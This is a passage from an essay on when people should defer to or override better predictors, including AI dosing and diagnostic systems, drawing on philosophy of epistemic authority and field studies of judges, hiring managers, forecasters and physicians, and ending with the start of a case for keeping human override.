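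For the pharmacist, the value of the habit depends on what interrupts it. If she works out her own dose every time and treats any difference as a surprise, she will stop to deliberate in about 340 cases out of 1,000, and the habit will save her no effort. The interruption has to come from something that is quicker to check than her own answer and a better sign of a mistake, such as an old date on a blood test. The habit also won't help with errors that surprise nobody. Quigley accepts that a habit of obedience can become so entrenched that even a construction site in the middle of the road may not interrupt it.

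## Whether an absurd answer from a better judge should be rejected

Raz let the pharmacist hold her own view of a recommended dose, as long as she did not act on it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people should also believe what a better judge believes, and should stop relying on their own evidence about the question. On this view, the pharmacist should believe that 1,750 mg is the right dose, rather than give it while privately thinking it too high. This makes clear mistakes harder to deal with, because someone who has set aside her own evidence may have no way to recognise one.

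*Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes Zagzebski's version of preemption, on which an authority's belief in some claim p gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Under her test for authority, which follows Raz's, I must judge, thinking as carefully as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting the authority's belief than by working the matter out myself. Raz himself accepted that preemption extends to belief, and wrote that people who do not let expert advice preempt their own assessment of the evidence do not benefit from that advice.

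Zagzebski supports this with an experiment on rats, described in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject predicts the next flash. Rats always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People pick green only about 75% of the time, so they can expect to be right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 plus 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should follow the expert's advice "all of the time".

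However, the parallel between belief and action is imperfect. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that a government can create a good reason to drive on the left just by ordering it, whereas an expert with no good grounds for a claim gives her listeners only a misleading reason to believe it.

### Lackey's objection

Zagzebski anticipates the objection that your doctor might tell you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She replies that you would trust your belief that nobody should take so many pills more than you trust your judgment that the doctor is a good guide to your health. You could therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority.

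Lackey doubts that Zagzebski is entitled to this reply. She imagines that a pastor she regards as a moral authority tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence against this, but on Zagzebski's view the pastor's word replaces it. The claim seems absurd only in light of that evidence, and comparing the claim with the evidence, she says, "just sounds like weighing". We also can't count on people to stop treating someone as an authority when they should. Members of closed groups often go on trusting teachers who say such things, because they judge their teachers by beliefs the group has taught them.

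She also attacks the argument from track records. People who may drop an expert for talking nonsense are not always following experts. A person could also match the rats' performance without any preemption, by treating the expert's word as evidence that always outweighs other evidence. Some policies should do better than the rats, such as following an authority except when what it says is highly doubtful.

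That last claim overlooks the harm the exception would do if a pharmacist doubted every dose that differed from the one she would have chosen. Lackey also suggests an exception for when someone *knows* that the authority is wrong. Nobody can know something false, so this exception would never lead anyone astray if applied correctly, but a person applying it has to rely on her belief that she knows, which can be wrong.

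Lackey prefers the total evidence view, on which an expert's judgment is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial, where jurors may hear from experts on both sides and must reach their own verdict. Experts who advise in this way must also be able to answer questions. In one of her cases, an oncologist, Matilda, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so in a hurried conversation. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may know it. But Lackey thinks her flat assertion is improper because she could not answer a single question about the scans. A pharmacist who passes on a dose from a system that gives no reasons is in much the same position when a doctor asks her why.

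### Grundmann's defence of preemption

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority* (2021), agrees with Zagzebski that an expert's judgment cancels the layperson's own evidence, but argues that laypeople can still reject most absurd answers. He explains the cancelling with a familiar example in which Fred sees widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. Their appearance is then no longer evidence of their colour. The colleague's remark is an undercutting defeater, which means that it removes Fred's support for thinking the widgets are red without showing that they are some other colour.

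On Grundmann's account, an expert's judgment works similarly. A pupil named Sara learns that, according to Einstein, two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Einstein has almost certainly considered everything Sara knows about simultaneity from daily life, and is much better at weighing it. If she weighs her own experience alongside his verdict, her confidence will move at least slightly away from his, and she has good reason to think any such move is a mistake.

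Grundmann attaches three conditions. Sara must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence that Einstein lacks, that he is relying on considerations from outside physics, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

Grundmann calls a judgment outrageous for a person if it gives her a strong impression, at the time, that it is false. He deliberately refers to an impression rather than a belief, because the impression can remain after she accepts that the judgment is true. For example, a student in an introductory logic course might find an argument clearly invalid, but his instructor, who is in too much of a hurry to explain, tells him it is valid. Grundmann thinks the student should accept her verdict, even though the argument may still look invalid to him. Similarly, a person can know that two lines in an optical illusion are equally long and still see one as longer.

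This definition helps him explain how a statement can still seem crazy to someone after it has cancelled her evidence against it. The evidence remains in her mind and produces that impression, but it no longer justifies anything. For the same reason, he rejects Zagzebski's own answer to the 4,000 pills case. A patient who stops trusting the doctor just because the order seems absurd is using evidence that the order has already cancelled.

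Grundmann also argues that seeming absurd does not show that a judgment is false. If 12 metres were added to a rope tied tightly around the equator, most people would expect the gap between the rope and the ground to be close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round, because 12 divided by 2π is about 1.9. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the contestant's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet in studies about 85% of people stay with their first choice.

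He thinks a feeling of absurdity is a fairly good guide in ordinary life. It tends to arise when a claim conflicts with what we already believe or is hard to follow. But expert findings are often new and unintuitive, so they will seem absurd more often than they should. He calls this an anti-expert bias.

These examples show that an absurd-seeming answer can be true, but we can learn little from them about how often it is. The rope and the Monty Hall puzzle are famous because they are surprising and true, and nobody collects the absurd answers that were typing errors. Grundmann considers whether absurdity might be a sign that the expert slipped, and replies that the vividness of the red is no sign that Fred's colleague was lying or confused. But the widgets differ from a pharmacist's doses. Under a red light even white widgets look red, so their color is no evidence that the colleague was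 wrong. Pharmacists do not find every dose absurd, and if correct doses rarely look absurd to them while misplaced decimal points usually do, an absurd-looking dose is evidence of a mistake.

A hospital could check this by counting how many of the recommendations its pharmacists found absurd turned out to be wrong. The result would be a fact about the system's record, so a pharmacist could use it without arguing about pharmacology. Grundmann's own account should allow this, because under it an expert's judgment cancels only evidence from the expert's domain.

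### Testing the line between domains

Grundmann separates domains by method rather than by subject. An astrophysicist is far better than a layperson at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing it once it is in the sky. Likewise, a doctor with a brain scan cannot overrule a patient who feels pain. Laypeople may also use what they know about other experts' views, logic, the meanings of words, and other disciplines. Grundmann tests this on eight absurd statements.

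| Absurd answer | What the layperson may use against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor orders 4,000 pills an hour for life. | She would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. | Reject |
| A doctor gives the same order in a community with no outside medical information. | Nothing | Accept |
| A calculator shows 2 + 2 = 5. | Mathematicians and textbooks disagree. | Reject |
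| A forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes. | Potatoes grow underground, where the wind is unlikely to pick them up. | Reject |
| A man says that each of five friends owes €450 of a €242 bill. | A part cannot be larger than the whole. | Reject |
| A pastor in an isolated community teaches that women are morally inferior to men. | Nothing | Accept |

Grundmann says the layperson may reject the answer in six of his eight cases. He accepts the results for the isolated communities because a rational belief can still be false. He says a patient facing such high stakes might need a second opinion before acting, but that this applies to all medical advice, absurd or not. This understates the difference, because an order far outside ordinary practice will usually do more harm if it is wrong, so a patient could reasonably demand more evidence before following it.

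The isolated communities are more worrying than he allows, because people can create isolation on purpose. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey raises a new, related objection to both the original and revised versions of preemption. An expert who wants to exploit people has good reason to keep them from hearing other experts.

The restaurant bill raises a different problem. The diners may reject €450 and €243 because each is more than the whole bill. But €241 is less than the whole bill, so they would need arithmetic to reject it, and arithmetic is the man's domain. It would be very strange if they could reject €243 but had to accept €241, when both are about five times too large.

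Grundmann says that a calculator is better than we are at hard sums but perhaps not at sums like 2 + 2, and if it isn't, we may use our own reasoning about the easy ones. By the same reasoning, the diners can reject €241 as well, because anyone can see that five such shares come to far more than €242. The test is then whether the authority is any better than they are at *this particular check*. That seems a better test than whether the check belongs to another discipline, and it explains why people can use a quick check to find a clear mistake without reconsidering the whole question.

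But the revised test is easy to abuse. Grundmann discusses people who decided that explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center, because the towers fell in 14 to 16 seconds and an object dropped from the top would have taken about 9. They thought this was a simple check anyone could make. Expert simulations showed that a collapse without explosives would take about that long. So a person needs some evidence that she is good at the check, beyond finding it easy.

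Allowing evidence about other experts also lets the pharmacist use much of the knowledge that the system's recommendation should replace. Her knowledge that nobody takes 17,500 mg of vancomycin at once is pharmacology, which she should set aside, but it is also knowledge of what other pharmacists and doctors do, which she may use. Most textbook facts can be described in both ways, but her estimate that tonight's patient needs 1,000 mg is only her own judgment, because the profession has no view about that patient. The line between her own reasoning and evidence about other experts is therefore blurred, but it still roughly separates clear mistakes from disagreements, as Raz needs.

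Many less reliable people who agree can also outweigh an expert. Grundmann imagines 1,000 laypeople, each slightly more than 50% reliable, who independently get the same answer to a sum, while an expert who is right 90% of the time gets a different one. In that case, we should believe the laypeople. On a question with two possible answers, 55 unanimous people who were each 51% reliable would be enough to outweigh the expert. But this depends on their errors being independent, and pharmacists who learned from the same textbooks may share the same mistakes.

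### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers would deny that this argument applies to AI, because they think an authority on what to believe must itself have beliefs and intend to communicate them. Rico Hauswald defends the idea of "artificial epistemic authorities". *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) presents his view as being that authority depends on function, and that a source can have it by being better placed than we are to provide reliable knowledge. Lange agrees, and points out that some systems already make fewer errors than human specialists. If a definition of authority excludes such systems because they lack beliefs, he takes that as a reason to give up the definition.

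Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy is not enough for expertise, which requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority. According to a summary from their institute in Zurich, an AI system on its own can hold only weak authority in certain contexts.

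This may be a reason for patients to trust the pharmacist and the system working together, but it does not settle what the pharmacist should do when she and the system disagree. To decide, she needs to know which of them is more often right, and the answer is the same whether or not the system understands anything. Understanding could still matter indirectly if systems without it are more prone than human experts to errors that any pharmacist would catch.

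Others object that nobody can hold an AI system accountable for what it says. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that large language models therefore cannot be authorities. Hauswald replied in early 2026 with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue more moderately, in *The Testimony Gap*, that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. A hospital could meet that condition by taking responsibility for the dosing system it adopts.

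The problem can arise even if the dosing system isn't an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that the categories "expert" and "scientific instrument" need not exclude each other. Even if the pharmacist treats the system as an instrument, she may still have to decide whether its reading should replace her own evidence.

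### Lange's four conditions

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an earlier form of the idea. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes it as the principle that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

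Lange rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks three standard objections to preemption are more serious for AI. The first is that authorities sometimes overlook things their users know. When a system has an excellent record, people are more likely to assume that it has already taken everything into account. Grundmann could reply that evidence the expert has not considered still counts, so users who ignore it are misapplying the preemption rule. But if people predictably misapply a rule, that is a good reason to give them a different one.

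His second objection is that reliance on a bad AI system can become entrenched, because the system can shape what people read and see, making it harder for them to discover that it is a bad source. He adds that AI systems lack the usual signs of failure, since they do not hesitate, express doubt or show their reasoning. This is true of an image classifier that returns only a label, but current language models can express doubt and write out reasoning. Those signs are useful only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong. The point about what people read is more troubling for Grundmann, because in his account laypeople often avoid absurd answers by knowing what other experts think. If they learn what other experts think from the same system that gives the answer, they could end up like the isolated patients.

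The third objection is that preemption makes people set aside their own grounds for belief and may not give them any others. A doctor who accepts an AI system's unexplained diagnosis in place of her own reasoning gives up her reasons without learning what supports the diagnosis.

Lange proposes a total evidence view for AI instead, on which the output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her own. He then turns this into a rule. The user withholds or reconsiders her deference under any of four conditions:

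- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, as with a dose for a newborn.
- **Evidence of unreliability:** the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **A conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **New evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a blood test from this morning.

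"Otherwise", Lange writes, the user defers.

This is very close to preemption with exceptions. Raz already held that directives outside an authority's jurisdiction have no force, and Grundmann already lets people use other experts' views and evidence that the expert lacks. Nobody has to keep deferring to a source that has proved unreliable. Lange's pharmacist and Zagzebski's both give 1,750 mg when none of the conditions holds, and both can reconsider when this morning's blood test is missing. Lange suggests that the user might then ask the system for an updated assessment, which is often better than working out a dose herself, because the new result does not make her better at calculating doses.

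The new-evidence condition allows more overrides when the user cannot see which data the system used. A pharmacist can then nearly always find it plausible that the system missed something, and she will soon override it whenever she disagrees. If the system lists its inputs, she can check whether the blood test is among them.

The list also omits clear mistakes. Suppose the system recommends 17,500 mg for an adult, using complete and current data. The case is within its domain, one bad dose is neither a systematic bias nor a recurring error, no comparable authority has given a recommendation, and the pharmacist has no new evidence about the patient. Taken literally, Lange's rule requires her to defer. His general view would let her weigh what she knows about ordinary doses, so the rule is stricter than the view it is meant to express. Grundmann would let her reject the dose because no other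 expert prescribes anything like it. Lange could fix the rule by adding clear mistakes as a fifth condition, or by counting the settled practice of the profession as a conflicting authority.

The two pharmacists might still act differently when both give the recommended 1,750 mg. A pharmacist who gives her doubts some weight will be a little less confident in the dose and might order an earlier blood test. She has no such reason to order one if the recommendation has cancelled her doubts. Lange also claims that his rule protects skills, because users have to stay alert for the four conditions. That seems optimistic, since a pharmacist can check a date of birth and a list of inputs for years without practising dose calculations.

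Preemption seems worst when people need to do the thinking themselves. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (2026), Lange argues that patients who let a chatbot's judgments replace their own undermine the self-knowledge and critical reflection that psychotherapy is supposed to develop. This would be a problem even if the chatbot were always right. He recommends weighting its outputs in proportion to their demonstrated reliability, but leaves open whether patients can keep doing this, since people tend to see a chatbot as more human the longer they talk to it.

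## The case for almost never overriding a better predictor

Lange's condition about new evidence resembles a famous earlier example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would still rely on the formula, however good its record, because the broken leg settles whether he will go and such injuries are too rare for anyone to have built them into the formula.

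Researchers now use "broken-leg case" for any case in which a statistical predictor lacks a decisive fact that justifies overriding it. The pharmacist faces one if this morning's blood test shows failing kidneys and the dosing system never received the result. This differs from a clear mistake like the 17,500 mg dose, which the system could produce even with complete data. She can spot either one without recalculating the dose.

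Meehl did not mean the story as a general licence to depart from formulas. His book reviewed about 20 studies comparing formulas with clinicians' judgment, and in every one the formula did at least as well. By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were close to 100 such comparisons, and the overall result had hardly changed. They concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and overturn more of its correct conclusions than its incorrect ones.

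One of the studies they describe, by Leli and Filskov, tested this directly. A rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests correctly classified 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians working from the same data correctly classified 58%. When the researchers showed them the rule's answers, they reached 75%, but they would have reached 83% by always following the rule.

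Clinicians seldom find out how their exceptions turned out. Every patient has some unusual feature, and without feedback clinicians can easily mistake it for a broken leg. Dawes and his co-authors suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding formulas more sparingly, though nobody had tested this properly. They therefore thought people should almost never override a better predictor, which leaves open how rare overrides should be.

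### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and gets 2% of them wrong. With only two options, reversing a recommendation either corrects an error or introduces one. Assume for now that leaving an error in place does as much harm as introducing one.

A reviewer reads 10,000 AI recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and reverses each one she flags as wrong. She flags 60% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones. She therefore corrects 120 errors but creates 490, and accuracy falls from 98% to 94.3%.

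The table shows what happens with other reviewers and a better system.

| System's error rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 120 | 490 | 94.3% |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 120 | 98 | 98.2% |
| 0.2% | 60% | 1% | 12 | about 100 | 98.9% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.01% | 20 | about 1 | 98.2% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 0.01% | 2 | about 1 | 99.8% |

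With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reviewer slightly improves the accuracy of the system that errs 2% of the time. If she reviews a system that errs only 0.2% of the time, she lowers its accuracy from 99.8% to about 98.9%, and only about one in nine of the recommendations she reverses is wrong.

In general, reversing every flagged recommendation helps only if the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is greater than the number of right recommendations per wrong one. That number is 49 for a system that errs 2% of the time and 499 for one that errs 0.2% of the time. A reviewer with a 60% hit rate has to keep her false-alarm rate below about 1.2% in the first case and 0.12% in the second. Raising fewer false alarms helps much more than catching more errors. Even if the original reviewer had caught all 200 errors, she would still have created 490 new ones.

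The last two rows describe a reviewer who reverses only what looks like a clear mistake. She misses 90% of the errors but almost never reverses a right recommendation. With the system that errs 2% of the time, she gets nearly the same accuracy as the reviewer in the second row, with about 21 overrides instead of 218. She also doesn't reduce the accuracy of the better system. These results are a strong reason not to override on a mere disagreement, but they give little reason not to override a clear mistake, as long as the reviewer can tell a clear mistake from a disagreement.

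### When one error is worse than the other

A reviewer should override a recommendation when the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of following it if it is wrong, exceeds the probability that it is right, multiplied by the cost of overriding it if it is right. If the two costs are equal, the reviewer should override only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Assuming equal costs is convenient, but the assumption is often a bad one.

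In the first row of the table, 120 of the 610 flagged recommendations are wrong, or about 20%. If following a wrong recommendation is as bad as overriding a right one, the reviewer should follow all 610. If it is ten times as bad, she should override whenever the probability of error is above one in eleven, or about 9%. She should then reverse all 610, although about four out of five of those reversals will be mistakes. Accuracy still falls to 94.3%, but the 120 corrections prevent as much harm as 1,200 mistaken reversals would cause, and she makes only 490.

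Overriding is harder to justify when the system is better. If the system errs 0.2% of the time and the reviewer still has a 5% false-alarm rate, only 12 of the about 511 recommendations she flags are wrong. Her reversals would do more good than harm only if following a wrong recommendation were more than 40 times as bad as overriding a right one.

Under the rule, the size of a possible mistake matters, but it doesn't justify an override by itself. A pharmacist who sees no sign of a serious mistake has no reason to think the dose is more likely to be wrong. But if she knows that one kind of error with this drug tends to do more damage than another, a weaker sign of that error is enough. She also has to consider the harm from changing the dose. If she thinks only about the patient's kidneys, she will want to reduce every high dose of vancomycin, but too little can leave a serious infection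 untreated. If she can repeat a blood test before the dose is due, she may not have to choose between those risks yet.

### Judges, hiring managers and merchants

Real reviewers' hit rates are not known in advance. Experiments with planted errors can estimate them, while field studies can show whether people's actual overrides improved results. Most of the best field evidence concerns simple scoring tools that predate current AI systems.

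*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions made in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

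These overrides are hard to judge because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and her co-authors therefore used the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their defendants' behavior gave a good indication of how often those detained by stricter judges would have offended or missed court. The researchers then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less skilled.

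Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

One possible remedy is to press judges to follow the tool more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. This is slight evidence against the view that fewer overrides would bring better results, although the change was brief and affected only defendants with high risk scores.

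A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is a more serious counterexample. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared bail hearings in which the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation with hearings in which the judge did not. Judges departed from the recommendation about 24% of the time when they saw it. Seeing it did not improve their decisions, and following it every time would have led to worse ones. The tool too often recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

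The two results are compatible. The Dane County tool did not make better decisions than the judges, so the case for deferring to a better predictor does not apply to it. The studies also used different methods. Angelova and her co-authors held the release rate fixed, which tests how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, which also reflect the officials' choice of how much risk to accept. A tool could rank people well and still recommend bail far too often because somebody set the cut-off in the wrong place. A court would do better to move that cut-off than to leave judges to correct it case by case.

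Hiring managers show a similar pattern to the bail judges. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went unhired.

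Their data on hiring after testing began cover 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Workers stayed for 6% to 7% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even after the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. Shorter stays matter in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

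The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where green applicants turned the job down. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. When yellow applicants were hired ahead of greens, the gap was only 4% and could easily have been chance. This suggests that managers' exceptions were often mistakes, particularly when they went furthest against the test, though a manager who made very few could have chosen them well.

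Both of those studies had to infer the effect of overrides from differences between people. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment that a car parts retailer ran to find out whether its merchants should be able to override a data-driven decision tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that the tool has less history to learn from when a product is new, while a merchant may already know who is buying it.

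### Forecasters who knew about the promotion

Sales forecasting offers the best evidence that ordinary professionals can improve on a statistical system. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff adjusted the forecasting software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

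*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier account of the research, explains why the staff had a chance of improving on the software's forecasts. The software often had no information about next month's promotion or a customer's planned price cut. Such broken-leg cases are common in this business.

Even so, the forecasters made far too many adjustments. On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and the food manufacturer adjusted 91%. The pharmaceutical company held 17 meetings a month to review forecasts, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a forecaster who makes a large adjustment will have to explain herself if she is wrong, so she tends to make one only when she has good information. Small adjustments need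 no such justification, and some staff seemed to make them just to show that they were doing their job.

Reducing a forecast was also much more likely to help than increasing it, and the obvious explanation is optimism about sales. More than a third of the increases at the three companies moved the forecast the wrong way. Across those companies, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, but the improvement would have been more than 20 points if staff had made only the reductions.

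The lesson from forecasting that applies to pharmacists is that people override better when they need a specific reason. Fildes and Goodwin recommended that forecasters record the reason for each adjustment. In their survey, 69% of companies said they already did this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. The forecasting results don't mean that a pharmacist should prefer large overrides to small ones. The size of a forecaster's adjustment was useful as a sign of how much she knew, but a large change to a dose might be a sign of panic.

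### Doctors and current AI systems

Language models can use the notes, letters and test results that older scoring tools ignored, so their users should less often have a decisive fact that the model lacks. Recent studies suggest that doctors still reject too many of these models' correct answers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that combines a language model with a search of medical texts. They could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

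That is a large improvement, but the physicians would have done better by adopting every answer CORA gave. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. In 219 cases, only one of the two was right, CORA or the physician's original answer. CORA was right in 171 of these, and the physicians failed to adopt its answer in 61. The physician was right in the other 48 and kept that answer in 31. So when the physicians held out against CORA in these disagreements, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

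Each physician judged whether the passages CORA cited supported its answer. When none did, the physicians rejected 33 right answers and 23 wrong ones. When at least one did, they rejected 28 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. A lack of support was therefore a better reason to reject an answer than disagreement alone, but rejecting unsupported answers was still wrong more often than not. The numbers are small, and exam questions leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient in person.

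*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that also support rarely overriding a better predictor. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In another, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but again did not reliably beat the AI alone. These results don't show that any particular override was harmful, but if physicians had mostly been right to depart from the AI's advice, they should have outperformed the AI alone.

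Doctors do sometimes choose well which AI recommendations to follow. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations and adopted some of them, mainly for tests, treatments and referrals they had left out. Their care plans then followed medical guidelines more closely, and very few of their changes made a plan worse. One physician rejected a recommendation to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. This was much closer to catching a clear mistake than to an ordinary disagreement, because a doctor can see that a confirmatory test is missing without reassessing the whole treatment.

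Once a person rejects an AI system's work, someone may also have to do that work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and about 680,000 chats. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats, and they could take over from it. They kept up the quality of service when monitoring software passed them a chat because the problem was beyond the agent, but they did less well when the reason was that the customer was already angry. This was partly because they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in those chats. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer's mood became hard to change, did better. The reversals in the table assume that a correct override fixes the problem immediately, but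 in work like this it often doesn't.

### The people who override well

The clearest objection to deference is that some people override well. The best 10% of bail judges beat the tool, so a rule against overrides would have made their decisions worse. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that the tool did not have.

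Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges also used private information, but badly. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff, which predict a good deal. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent offence while on release. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. So private information can justify an override, but people who have it may not use it well.

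It is also hard to tell who the skilled people are. The good judges had similar experience and political affiliations to the rest, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the tool, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones did. A hospital would have the same trouble. If a pharmacist's overrides are right 60% of the time, the hospital would need to check about 150 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing her from someone who was right half the time. If she makes one override a week, that will take about three years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the system by then.

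Another reply is that the studies may have scored people on the wrong aim. The fourth company in the forecasting research, a retailer, appeared to have terrible forecasters, whose upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin then found that the staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting likely sales. That is a sensible thing to estimate, and it always gives a higher number. The staff still deserved some criticism, because they called these figures forecasts and had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

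*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the omitted payoff problem. It is especially serious in sentencing, where a judge may properly care about just punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may have been chosen for those other reasons. The problem is smaller in the bail study, because under the law there, judges were to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. Among the firms in the hiring study that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

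People can't justify every override by citing aims the tool doesn't measure, either. The review describes research on sentencing in Virginia, where judges tended to depart from a risk tool in predictable ways. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, which might reflect a legitimate view about who deserves a second chance. But judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences, which no proper aim of sentencing explains.

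Anyone who defends an override by appealing to another aim should therefore be able to name that aim, and should preferably have named it before the case came up. Respect for a patient's refusal of treatment easily meets that standard, and a hospital that counted the pharmacist's decision to withhold the dose as a failed override would be measuring the wrong thing.

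## The case for always keeping a human override

Much of the case for a permanent human override does not depend on better results. The evidence about bail judges and hiring managers concerns how often people's overrides improve results. A hospital could accept all of that evidence and still insist that its pharmacists be able to refuse a recommended dose, even if they never improved on the dosing system.

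### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose the patient's kidneys fail after a dose of 1,750 mg, and his family want to know who chose it. If the system's orders go straight to the drug cabinet, the hospital can offer them an engineer at the vendor who had never heard of the patient, or a manager who approved the system two years ago for thousands of patients. If a pharmacist could have stopped the dose, the family can ask her why she didn't. She may have a good answer. Somebody owes the family an answer, even if the system rarely makes mistakes.

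People may also want to challenge a decision, and for that they need someone with the power to change it. Their challenges bring in new information. A man turned down by a benefits system may know that the income on his file belongs to a cousin with the same name, and he is probably the only person who does. Relying on challenges means staff don't have to recheck undisputed cases, but it only works if people learn about the decision and what it was based on.

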